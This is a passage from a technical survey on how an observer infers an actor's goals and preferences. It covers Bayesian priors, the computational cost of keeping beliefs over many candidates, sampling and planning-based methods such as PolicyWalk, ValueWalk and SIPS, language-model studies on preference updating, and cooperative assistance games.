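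The best policy is to work for the first few steps, then look, and go back to work if the actor is still walking. Early looks are a waste because they give little information. Suppose the actor starts in the middle and never hesitates. After one step, a look shows little more than which way the actor is going, which gives 0.85 nats. After five steps, a look gives 2.02 nats, because an actor bound for one of the nine nearest doors has already stopped. After ten steps, it gives 3.04 nats, which is all the information there is about the actor's goal. But the observer won't usually wait that long, because it also wants to open the door soon after the actor arrives.

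Over 1,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average of 205, compared with 223 for an observer that could always see the actor without penalty, 157 for one that ignored the actor and only worked, and 68 for one that never worked. Well-timed looks therefore provided most of the benefit of constant watching. But a single look can reveal this actor's goal because it walks straight to its door, whereas a noisy actor would require several. Amato and Baisero could not solve versions with more than about 6,000 states with their chosen planning software, and suggest faster approximate methods for larger problems.

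### What a prior is worth

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the evidence, so evidence and prior knowledge are interchangeable. If a candidate has prior probability p, the odds against it are (1 − p)/p, and it needs

ln [(1 − p)/p] ≈ ln (1/p)

nats of evidence to draw level with all its rivals together. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, p is 0.001 and the true one needs 6.9 nats. If the observer has reason to give it a probability of 0.1, it needs only 2.2 nats, as it would on a list of about ten.

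A good prior therefore acts like a smaller candidate set. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and an actor that is right 80% of the time, 110 observations were enough for a 1% error. If the observer knows that only ten of the candidates are possible, 65 are enough.

Usually the prior only makes some candidates more likely. Suppose the observer spreads 90% of its belief evenly over ten favourites and 10% evenly over the other 990. The entropy of the prior replaces ln N in Fano's inequality. Here it is 3.09 nats, the same as for 22 equally likely candidates, and the minimum number of observations falls from 36 to 16. This minimum applies to an error rate averaged over the prior, so it assumes that the true goal is among the favourites nine times out of ten.

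The observer can get such a prior from other actors. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the rewards of different people, or of one person in different tasks, come from a common distribution that the observer doesn't know. The observer estimates this distribution and the individual rewards together. If 15 of the first 20 people in the kitchen wanted the kettle, the helper can start with odds of about 3 to 1 that the next person wants it too. More recent work gets priors from language models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people tend to want.

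### Asking a language model what matters

A demonstration shows what someone did, but not which parts of the situation they cared about. If a person guides a robot arm in a wide arc round a laptop, they may want to keep the arm away from the laptop, keep it close to themselves, or move it in a curve. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a spoken instruction and a language model to narrow down these possibilities.

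A robot hands a mug of coffee to someone across a table. Nineteen numbers represent the situation, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. A simulated user may care about any of five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's angle. Each feature can be good, bad or irrelevant, so there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the user cares about nothing. If a user cares about a single feature and says only "laptop", two of the 242 preferences remain, and the demonstrations have to show whether the user wants the mug near the laptop or far from it.

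GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers matter. The reward is a neural network that takes all 19 as input. During training, Hwang and colleagues add random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalise the network if its predicted reward changes. The network can still use such a number if doing so improves its fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty, so the marks work like a prior that makes some rewards unlikely without excluding them.

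They compared Masked IRL with two other methods. One gave the network the instruction but no mask, and the other used the mask to set every irrelevant number to zero. All three learned from 40 preferences and then adapted to 30 new ones. The score was how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two unseen trajectories. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. On average, the method without a mask needed 4.7 times as many to reach a comparable score.

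Setting numbers to zero worked well when the masks were correct, needing at most 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL. It did poorly with masks from the language model, and its disadvantage grew with more demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues think this is because no demonstration can recover a number wrongly set to zero.

When a person gives a vague instruction such as "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time.

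The method also worked on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts recorded by moving the arm by hand. When the learned reward was used to select the best recorded trajectory for a new preference, the gap between the selected trajectory and the true best was 45% smaller than with the unmasked method, and 59% smaller when the masks were correct. The difference between those two figures is due to the language model's errors. All of these results come from a single task with a few objects, and the experts were demonstrating preferences they had been told to demonstrate.

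### Do language models learn from what a user chooses?

A language model can also be the observer, but it needs to update its beliefs after each choice as well as start with sensible ones. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) used flight booking to study how a program could infer a traveller's preferences from what they said. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) used flight booking to test whether language models can infer preferences from what a traveller chooses.

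Each session has five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then receives the user's choice. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each of these features a fixed weight of −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are up to 5⁴ = 625 sets of weights.

No method could reliably identify the weights in a session this short. Doubling every weight leaves a user's choices unchanged, but even when weights that produce the same choices are grouped together, about 545 kinds of user remain. A choice among three flights provides at most ln 3 = 1.10 nats of information, so reliably identifying one of 545 takes at least six choices. The model has seen only four when it makes its last recommendation. It can still recommend good flights, because many different weights favour the same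 flight.

A Bayesian program that keeps a probability for each weight is the natural benchmark. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared Google's Gemma 2 models with such a program and found that the models did poorly. Their recommendations also got no better from round to round, so extra observations did not help them.

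Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned some models to predict the user's true choices in example sessions, and others to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. Copying the program worked better. A likely reason is that nobody could predict the user's choice in the first round, so the true answer is partly noise, while the Bayesian recommendation shows what to conclude from the evidence so far. They also report that the skill carried over to new domains.

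In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, examined what the two kinds of training had changed. They counted how often each version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 recommended the same flight as the Bayesian program.

| Version of Gemma 2 | Agreement with the Bayesian program |
|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | close to 33%, the rate for random guesses |
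| Trained on users' true choices | 69% |
| Trained on the program's recommendations | 84% |

The last version had learned to copy the program it was scored against, so some advantage was to be expected. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true choices.

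Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each version's beliefs about the user from the activity in its middle layers. The version trained on the program's recommendations had more accurate beliefs. Transferring those beliefs into the version trained on true choices improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the other version's. The version trained on true choices therefore also made less use of its beliefs.

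Bayes' rule gives the same belief whatever order the observations come in, as long as the user's preferences stay fixed. The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models' predictions often depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found no significant change in either fine-tuned version when they shuffled the earlier rounds. These results show that small models from 2024 can be taught such updating in a task with simulated users who never err, but not how well the largest current models do it without special training.

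### When the prior is wrong

Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Suppose an assistant assigns 99% probability to the user caring mostly about price and spreads the remaining 1% over all other goals. Each of the other goals then has a prior about 100 times smaller than under an even spread, and needs an extra ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence. If users never err, as in the flight task, a single choice that no price-minded user would make provides all of this evidence. But if the shortest flight is always also the cheapest, the choices of a user who wants a short flight give the assistant no reason to drop its assumption.

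If the prior on the true goal is too small by a factor of k, the observer needs ln k more nats of evidence. This is a small amount if the observer keeps watching, but an observer with a confident prior also stops sooner. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants the kettle, and the helper watches until the odds on the kettle reach 99 to 1 for or against.

| Helper's prior for the kettle | Average number of steps | How often the helper is wrong |
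|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.39% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 6.2% |

When the person wants the kettle, a helper that gives the kettle a prior of 0.1 watches for only one step more than the unbiased helper, but it is wrong 16 times as often, because two steps towards the fridge are enough to convince it that the person wants the fridge. This prior works well if 90% of visitors do want the fridge, since the helper then watches for 3.7 steps on average and has an error rate of 0.7%. If far fewer do, it makes many more mistakes than odds of 99 to 1 would imply. With a prior of 0.01 for the kettle, the odds for the fridge are 99 to 1 before the person has moved, so the helper doesn't watch at all.

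A prior of exactly zero, such as one set by a mask, is even worse because no evidence can raise it.

To guard against a misleading informed prior, the observer can average it with an even spread over all N candidates. Each candidate then has at least half the probability that either prior would give it, so the true one needs at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats more evidence than under the better of the two. In the kitchen example, one step supplies more than that on average. The helper that was 99% sure of the fridge would start at 74.5% and would have to watch the person.

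## What does it cost to keep beliefs over many candidates?

A prior that gives every candidate some probability keeps the observer from ruling any out in advance, but the observer then has to update the probability of every candidate after each observation. Suppose the helper wants to learn 20 yes-or-no preferences, such as whether the person takes milk and whether they like the window open. If any combination is possible, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. Twenty observations are enough to identify the right one if the person never errs and each observation reveals a different preference, but the helper has to check more than a million candidates against the first observation alone.

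With 40 preferences, the helper needs 40 observations, and the list grows to about 1.1 trillion candidates. The work for each observation grows with the number of candidates, N, even though the number of observations grows only with the logarithm of N.

### Scoring, planning and memory

An exact update takes one multiplication per candidate. If the person never errs, each observation halves the list, so all 20 updates take about 2.1 million checks. If the person acts in line with each preference only 80% of the time, the helper can't rule out any candidate. To keep the chance of getting any of the 20 preferences wrong below 1%, it can watch each preference until it has seen one answer six more times than the other. This takes about ten observations per preference, or 200 in total. The updates then take about 210 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

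Computing the action probabilities usually takes much longer than multiplying them. The Boltzmann formula uses the action values under each candidate, which the helper has to find by solving a planning problem. Planning for all 1,048,576 candidates takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond each, or about 12 days at a second each. The helper can plan once and store the policies, but if somebody moves the kettle, it has to plan again.

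Each candidate's probability takes 8 bytes to store, so 20 preferences require 8.4 megabytes. Storing a policy for each of those candidates would take about 34 gigabytes with 1,000 states and four actions. With 40 preferences, the probabilities alone would need 8.8 terabytes.

Planning can take too much computation even when there are very few candidate goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tests standard Bayesian inference on a maze where the actor uses keys to open doors and collect one of three gems. The maze has about 100,000 states. The program spent 55 minutes computing policies before the first observation, but the policies were so poor that the probability of each gem stayed at one third. In a computer-security problem with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, the program planned for five hours and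 still gave every goal a probability of 1/20.

### When preferences can be kept separate

The helper doesn't always need a table of a million entries. Suppose its prior treats the 20 preferences as independent, and each observation depends on only one of them. Whether the person pours milk, for instance, depends only on whether they like milk. The belief then stays a product of 20 separate beliefs:

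P(θ₁, …, θ₂₀ | observations) = P(θ₁ | observations of θ₁) × … × P(θ₂₀ | observations of θ₂₀).

This is a *factored* belief. The helper stores 20 numbers, changes one of them after each observation, and loses nothing.

After an observation that depends on two preferences at once, the belief no longer factors. Suppose the milk and the sugar are on the same tray, and the person fetches the tray if they want either. The helper starts with a probability of ½ for each. When the person fetches the tray, they must want at least one, so three equally likely combinations remain: milk only, sugar only, or both. Milk and sugar now each have a probability of ⅔. If the helper stores only those two numbers and multiplies them, it gets 4/9 for both, which should be ⅓, and 1/9 for neither, which should be 0.

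The error matters at the next step. If the person leaves the milk alone, they must want the sugar. A helper with the full belief infers this immediately, but one with a factored belief still gives sugar a probability of ⅔ and needs another observation.

The helper can fix this by keeping milk and sugar together in a table of four entries and everything else separate, which takes 22 numbers. If observations link the preferences in four groups of five, four tables of 32 entries are enough. If they link the preferences in a chain (milk to sugar, sugar to biscuits and so on), the helper can store 19 tables of four entries and still calculate exact probabilities by working along the chain. If they link every preference to every other, the helper needs the full table again.

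Movement tends to link beliefs about the rewards in different places, because an action's value adds up the rewards along a whole route. Someone who walks left may like the kettle or may dislike the draught on the right. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a grid of nine tiles, where the walk ends at a goal in one corner. The observer's prior treats the nine rewards as independent, but after 50 observed steps they are correlated, which nine separate beliefs could not represent. The goal's reward can be negative only if other tiles also have negative rewards, because the actor might be going to the goal to escape from them.

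### Sampling rewards

When the observer can neither list the candidates nor factor its belief, it can represent the belief by a sample of reward functions. If 700 of 1,000 sampled reward functions assign the kettle a higher value than the fridge, the probability that the person prefers the kettle is about 0.7.

Ramachandran and Amir drew such samples in 2007 with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the changed reward is more probable given the prior and the observations, the chain moves there. If it is half as probable, the chain moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the observer never has to add up the probabilities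 of all possible rewards.

Each proposed reward could require a new round of planning. PolicyWalk reduces the amount of planning by storing the best policy for the current reward. While that policy remains the best, the action values are linear functions of the rewards and take little computation. When a change in the reward makes some other action better, PolicyWalk replans from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps.

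Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over rewards for S states, PolicyWalk needs only a number of steps proportional to S², provided the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/S. If β stays the same, smaller rewards make the actor more random, so this condition changes the behaviour model, although they argue that it is no real restriction because the observer can scale the rewards up again afterwards. If the largest reward stays at 1, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with S and equals e⁴⁰⁰ for ten states, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. This is only an upper limit, and PolicyWalk did well in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee fast sampling when the actor is good at choosing.

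In practice, planning made PolicyWalk slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a successor called ValueWalk in 2024, which works in the opposite direction. It proposes a set of action values and then computes the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

This takes a subtraction, whereas PolicyWalk would have to plan. It also makes the direction in which the probability rises easy to calculate, so ValueWalk can propose large changes that are still plausible. The table gives the computing time per *effective sample*, which is as much information as one independent draw would provide. The middle column shows a version of PolicyWalk that also uses the direction in which the probability rises.

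| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with guided steps | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18 s | 0.77 s |

PolicyWalk would need 68 hours to produce 1,000 effective samples with 144 states, while ValueWalk would need 13 minutes. The two methods produced matching beliefs on the nine-tile grid.

A chain can also fail without any obvious symptom. Small changes to the reward produce nearly identical samples, and the chain rejects most large random changes. Suppose two very different rewards explain the walk, one by a love of tea and the other by a dislike of draughts, and nothing in between is plausible. A chain that starts near one explanation may stay there for the whole run, and the observer would then conclude that it is the only one.

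### Asking a planner about each goal

With a list of goals, the observer doesn't need a policy for every state. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner used general-purpose planning programs, which search for a single plan from the actor's starting point. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. The more the observed actions add to the cost, the less probable the goal. If the person has taken two steps to the right, a plan for reaching the kettle that includes those steps is four steps longer than the direct route, but the same steps are on the way to the fridge.

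This works in environments with far too many states to compute a full policy, but the observer has to solve two planning problems per goal each time it updates its belief. With 20 goals and an update after each of 30 actions, that makes 1,200 planning problems. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky point out in *GRAIL* (2026) that calling a planner for each observed trajectory can cause delays when the observer has to respond quickly.

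Another weakness, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify, is that methods of this kind assume the actor can always still reach its goal. Suppose someone wants the blue gem but uses their only key on the wrong door. No plan that includes this action leads to the blue gem, so the observer rejects the true goal because of the actor's mistake. A helper with a spare key would most need to recognise the goal at that moment.

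### Planning only as far as the actor has

In 2020 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues addressed both problems with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Their actor plans in stages instead of working out a complete plan in advance. It searches a limited number of states, typically a few dozen, picks a promising partial plan, follows it to the end and then searches again. The size of each search is random, and the search itself is partly random. Such an actor can walk past a key it will need later, or waste one, because it didn't look far enough ahead.

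The observer keeps a collection of weighted guesses, or *particles*. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan that the actor might be following. The observer repeats the same steps for each new observation.

1. If a particle's plan already covers this moment, the observer reads off the next action. Otherwise it runs one short search to extend the plan.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of what it saw, given that plan.
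3. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, it *resamples*, copying the heavy particles and dropping light ones.

This reduces computation because the observer has to extend only a few plans at any moment and never plans for situations that don't come up. It also suits actors that choose a route and then follow it, because a particle models all the steps of a route as the result of one plan.

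Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inference that computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal, with the computation focused on randomly chosen states. They also included a version that focused on the states the actor was going to visit. No real observer could use that version, because it requires the actor's path in advance, but it is a useful benchmark. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

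| Problem | Goals | SIPS | Policy for each goal | Policy for each goal, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (125 states) | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the small taxi problem, computing all the policies in advance is faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the three larger problems, computing them in advance is unworkable unless the observer knows the path, while SIPS does nearly as well as the benchmark without knowing the path. SIPS also assigns high probability to the true goal sooner. Halfway through the block-spelling trajectories, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.83, compared with 0.29 for the benchmark.

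Some of that advantage comes from the test, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect trajectories with the same model of the actor that SIPS assumes. They also tested SIPS on other actors in two of the problems. With trajectories from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the words. With Boltzmann-rational actors, the figures were 58% and 82%. Five people is a small sample, but the results suggest that the method doesn't need the actor to match the model exactly.

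In a pilot study, eight people watched ten gem-hunting trajectories and said which gem they thought the actor wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the benchmark. In one trajectory, the actor heads towards the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. People and SIPS switched to the blue gem at that point. The benchmark still favoured the yellow one, because under Boltzmann noise an actor may well undo a step for no reason.

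SIPS still starts from a list of goals. With ten particles per goal, as in these tests, a million goals would require ten million particles. Resampling can also drop the true goal after misleading early actions. SIPS has an optional step that brings back dropped goals if they lie close to the actor's current position, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out of the reported runs because accuracy was good without it. The results therefore give little evidence of how well SIPS recovers after dropping the true goal.

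### Proposing goals instead of listing them

A friend who gets up and walks to the kitchen could want any of thousands of things, and nobody considers them all. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends SIPS to such cases. The observer uses cues in the actor's behaviour to come up with possible goals, then checks them by planning.

In one game, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word that the observer doesn't know. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the letters. The computation needed for exact inference is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning effort per goal at each action, and T is the number of actions. With 807 words, 100 search steps per word at each action, and 12 actions, the total is nearly a million search steps.

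Their method completes the tower the actor has just built into a word, using statistics about which letters tend to go together. If the blocks spell "ink", it may propose "pink". If the actor then puts a "t" on the "p", "pink" is still a natural completion of "ink", but stacking the "t" there would be a strange step toward "pink". The planning check therefore lowers the weight of "pink", and resampling will probably remove it. When a goal is first proposed, the observer also divides its weight by the probability of proposing it, so a word doesn't gain credibility just because it was likely to be proposed.

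The table gives the average time per action and the average probability of the true word. For sampling methods, it also gives the standard deviation of that probability between runs.

| Method | Time per action | Probability of true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 s | 0.153 | 0 |
| Proposals checked by planning, 2 hypotheses | 0.08 s | 0.177 | 0.218 |
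| Proposals checked by planning, 50 hypotheses | 0.95 s | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals only, 50 hypotheses | 0.003 s | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The version with two hypotheses is about 90 times as fast as exact inference and gives the true word a slightly higher average probability. One possible reason for the higher average is that overconfidence can raise it. If the right belief is 60% for one word and 40% for another, an observer with that belief gives the true word an average probability of 0.52, while one that puts everything on the likelier word averages 0.60. Exact inference is also optimal only when words and actions come up as often as the model predicts, which may not hold for the 16 test stacks because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed them by hand.

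Variation between runs is the more serious problem. With two hypotheses, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a single run may give the right word a probability close to one or leave it out entirely. Keeping 50 hypotheses makes the answer much steadier and is still nearly eight times as fast as exact inference.

A hundred people played the same game, typing in their guesses as the actions unfolded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the overlap between each method's beliefs and the average human guesses, with 1 being a perfect match. The method with planning and two hypotheses scored 0.35, exact inference 0.31, and proposals alone between 0.30 and 0.32. The overlap between two random halves of the human group was 0.44. The differences are small, and the researchers chose the number of hypotheses and the proposal rule partly to match these people. The results are clearer in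 cases where the actions would be irrational if the goal were an obvious word. Both people and the method with planning did considerably better in those cases than proposals alone, which suggests that people do check whether an action makes sense for a goal.

The method depends on good cues. Letter statistics work well for spelling, but somebody has to find similar statistics for each new kind of task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting them from language models.

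### Learning a policy for each goal in advance

If the observer will face the same short list of goals many times, it can do the heavy computation beforehand. GRAIL, the method of Elhadad and colleagues, learns one policy for each goal from demonstrations by actors pursuing that goal. When a new actor appears, the observer doesn't need a planner. It compares each observed action with the action each policy predicts and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference.

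The learned policies can also capture habits that planning would miss. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of a person whose grocery store is to the north-east and whose workplace is to the south-east. The person can reach the store equally fast by going north first or east first, but always goes north first because they like the park. If the person sets off east, an observer that assumes only efficient behaviour cannot tell where they are going, but one that has seen their earlier walks knows that they are probably going to work.

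They reproduced this on a small grid with two goals and compared GRAIL with GRAQL, a 2022 method that learns action values for each goal by trial and error, on the assumption that the actor does the same. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition and falls with missed or mistaken identifications. With 20 to 40% of each walk observed, GRAIL scored 1 and GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

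The next table gives F1 scores for six goals. The wasteful actor turned around and back before every action. GRAIL learned its policies by either behavioural cloning or adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

| Actor | Share of walk seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
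| Wasteful | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Learning from demonstrations helps most when the actor is inefficient in a consistent way. For an actor that took the shortest path to one of only two or four goals, GRAQL scored higher than every version of GRAIL. The averages come from ten runs that often differed a lot, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The test actors also had the same habits as the demonstrators, which is the most favourable case for GRAIL.

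Cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with 300 seconds for GRAQL, and used seven demonstrations per goal. Six goals therefore take half a minute and 42 demonstrations, but the million combinations of 20 preferences would take 61 days and 7.3 million demonstrations, so learning in advance only suits short lists of goals. GRAIL also ranks goals without giving each a probability, so an observer can't use it to stop watching when the odds reach 99 to 1. Elhadad and colleagues name calibrated probabilities as a possible improvement.

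### Trading computation for observations

Several of these methods save work by leaving candidates out, which has the same effect as giving them a prior of zero. Suppose the observer has 1,000 equally likely candidates and draws 100 at random, with replacement. The sample will include the true candidate only 9.5% of the time. If it doesn't, further observations only help the observer choose among wrong answers. The observer would need about 4,600 draws to have a 99% chance of including the true candidate, which is more work than going through the whole list. Sampling a long list is therefore worthwhile only if something guides the draws towards plausible candidates.

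Dropping candidates later is safer but can still go wrong. Suppose the helper in the kitchen drops any goal whose probability falls below 2%. One time in 65, a person who wants the kettle gets three steps closer to the fridge before getting three steps closer to the kettle, and the helper rules out the kettle. If the person then takes ten steps to the left, the correct odds are 16,384 to 1 in favour of the kettle, but this helper is still certain that they want the fridge. The chance of such an error stays at 1.5% under this rule, whereas with exact updates it shrinks towards zero as the helper keeps watching.

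The helper can recover if its method can propose the kettle again, but it must then compare that goal with everything the person has done so far, so it has to keep the whole record. If it proposes one new goal after each of 30 actions and checks each one against all the actions so far, it makes 465 comparisons, while following a single goal from the start takes only 30. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, for this reason, the computation their 2024 method needs grows with the square of the number of actions in the worst case, although reusing earlier calculations keeps the growth close to linear in practice. Forgetting old observations would guarantee linear growth, but the helper would lose the evidence they contained.

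Even when a method can recover a true goal it has dropped, it may do so late. In one of the block-stacking tests, the word was "chump", but the early blocks made "jump" and "hump" look more likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions. With two hypotheses, the sampling method needed less computation but mostly missed the word until the twelfth and last action, as did most of the people.

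An observer can also use more computation to learn from fewer observations. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares ValueWalk with AVRIL, a 2021 method that saves time by keeping only one estimate of the action values. On three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes and ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. With 15 demonstrations, both performed almost as well as the expert, but ValueWalk needed fewer to reach that level. AVRIL's shortcut also made it overconfident. On the nine-tile grid, its belief was so narrow that the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle looked extremely unlikely, although AVRIL was at a disadvantage there because it didn't use a model of the environment.

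Choosing the most informative demonstration also reduces the number of observations needed by using more computation, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. Bajgar and colleagues reduced it by running extra simulations of the actor only from the starting points that looked most promising. Simulating every starting point equally often took about twice as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

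Whether to use more computing or collect more demonstrations depends on the setting. A few hours of computing usually cost less than another day of a helicopter pilot's time. But a helper that must clear the way before the person reaches the kettle has only a few seconds to compute, so it may have to use a more approximate belief.

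## What changes when the observed agent wants to be understood?

So far the actor has behaved as if nobody were watching. But a person who expects the helper to clear the way to the kettle has a reason to make their goal easier to infer. In the airport hall with two gates, an ordinary passenger may turn at once or walk up the middle first, because both routes are equally short. A passenger who wants to be understood turns at the first step, which shows which gate they are heading for without making the walk longer.

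An actor is *pedagogic* if it chooses actions partly to inform the observer, and *literal* if it acts as it would alone. An observer is literal if it assumes the actor is literal, and *pragmatic* if it assumes the actor is pedagogic. Pedagogic actions can greatly reduce the number of observations needed to identify the goal, but a pragmatic observer may misread a literal actor.

### The assistance game

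Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation a formal definition, which later papers call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and an assistant, and the following parts:

- a set of states S, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on what both players do;
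- a candidate set Θ of possible objectives, of which only the human knows the true one, θ;
- one reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which scores both players;
- a prior P₀ over starting states and objectives, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

At each step the players see the state, act, and see each other's actions. The assistant can base its choices on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected discounted reward.

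If a robot uses plain IRL to infer that someone wants coffee, and adopts that objective as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward in an assistance game avoids this because the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is a separate objective in the game.

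### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

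A literal human makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each if it is exactly ½. An assistant that sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼. Since it will learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if θ were ¼, so it makes 90 staples.

This is a poor result for someone who is nearly indifferent. At θ = 0.49, 90 staples are worth 45.9, while 50 of each are worth 50. If the human makes one of each instead of two staples, they lose 0.02 on their own items. But the assistant then infers that θ is close to ½ and makes 50 of each, which gains 4.1.

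Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each item followed by 50 of each is worth 51. So making one of each is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each when θ is between these values, so a literal human is not the best partner even for an assistant that expects one.

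The average gain is small, because few values of θ are that close to ½. Over all values, signalling raises the expected total from 69 to 69.27. But an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28, so a single signal provides 98% of what full knowledge would add.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested informative demonstrations on a grid. A simulated human steered a robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random place and acted alone. The robot was a literal observer that used maximum-entropy IRL. A literal demonstrator went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The pedagogic demonstrator chose the trajectory τ that maximised

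φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory collects, and φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see on average from someone with objective θ. The weight η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be clear. In one case this demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 random objectives, with either three or ten features. The pedagogic demonstrations led to better robot behaviour and more accurate estimates of the reward in both cases (p < 0.0001). The robot did best when it assumed the human was somewhat noisy. If it assumed pure noise, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfection, many objectives predicted the same trajectory, so the human couldn't show which was right. The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its demonstrations, so the results show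 what good teaching could achieve, not whether people teach this well.

### Planning for two

Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a single-agent problem.

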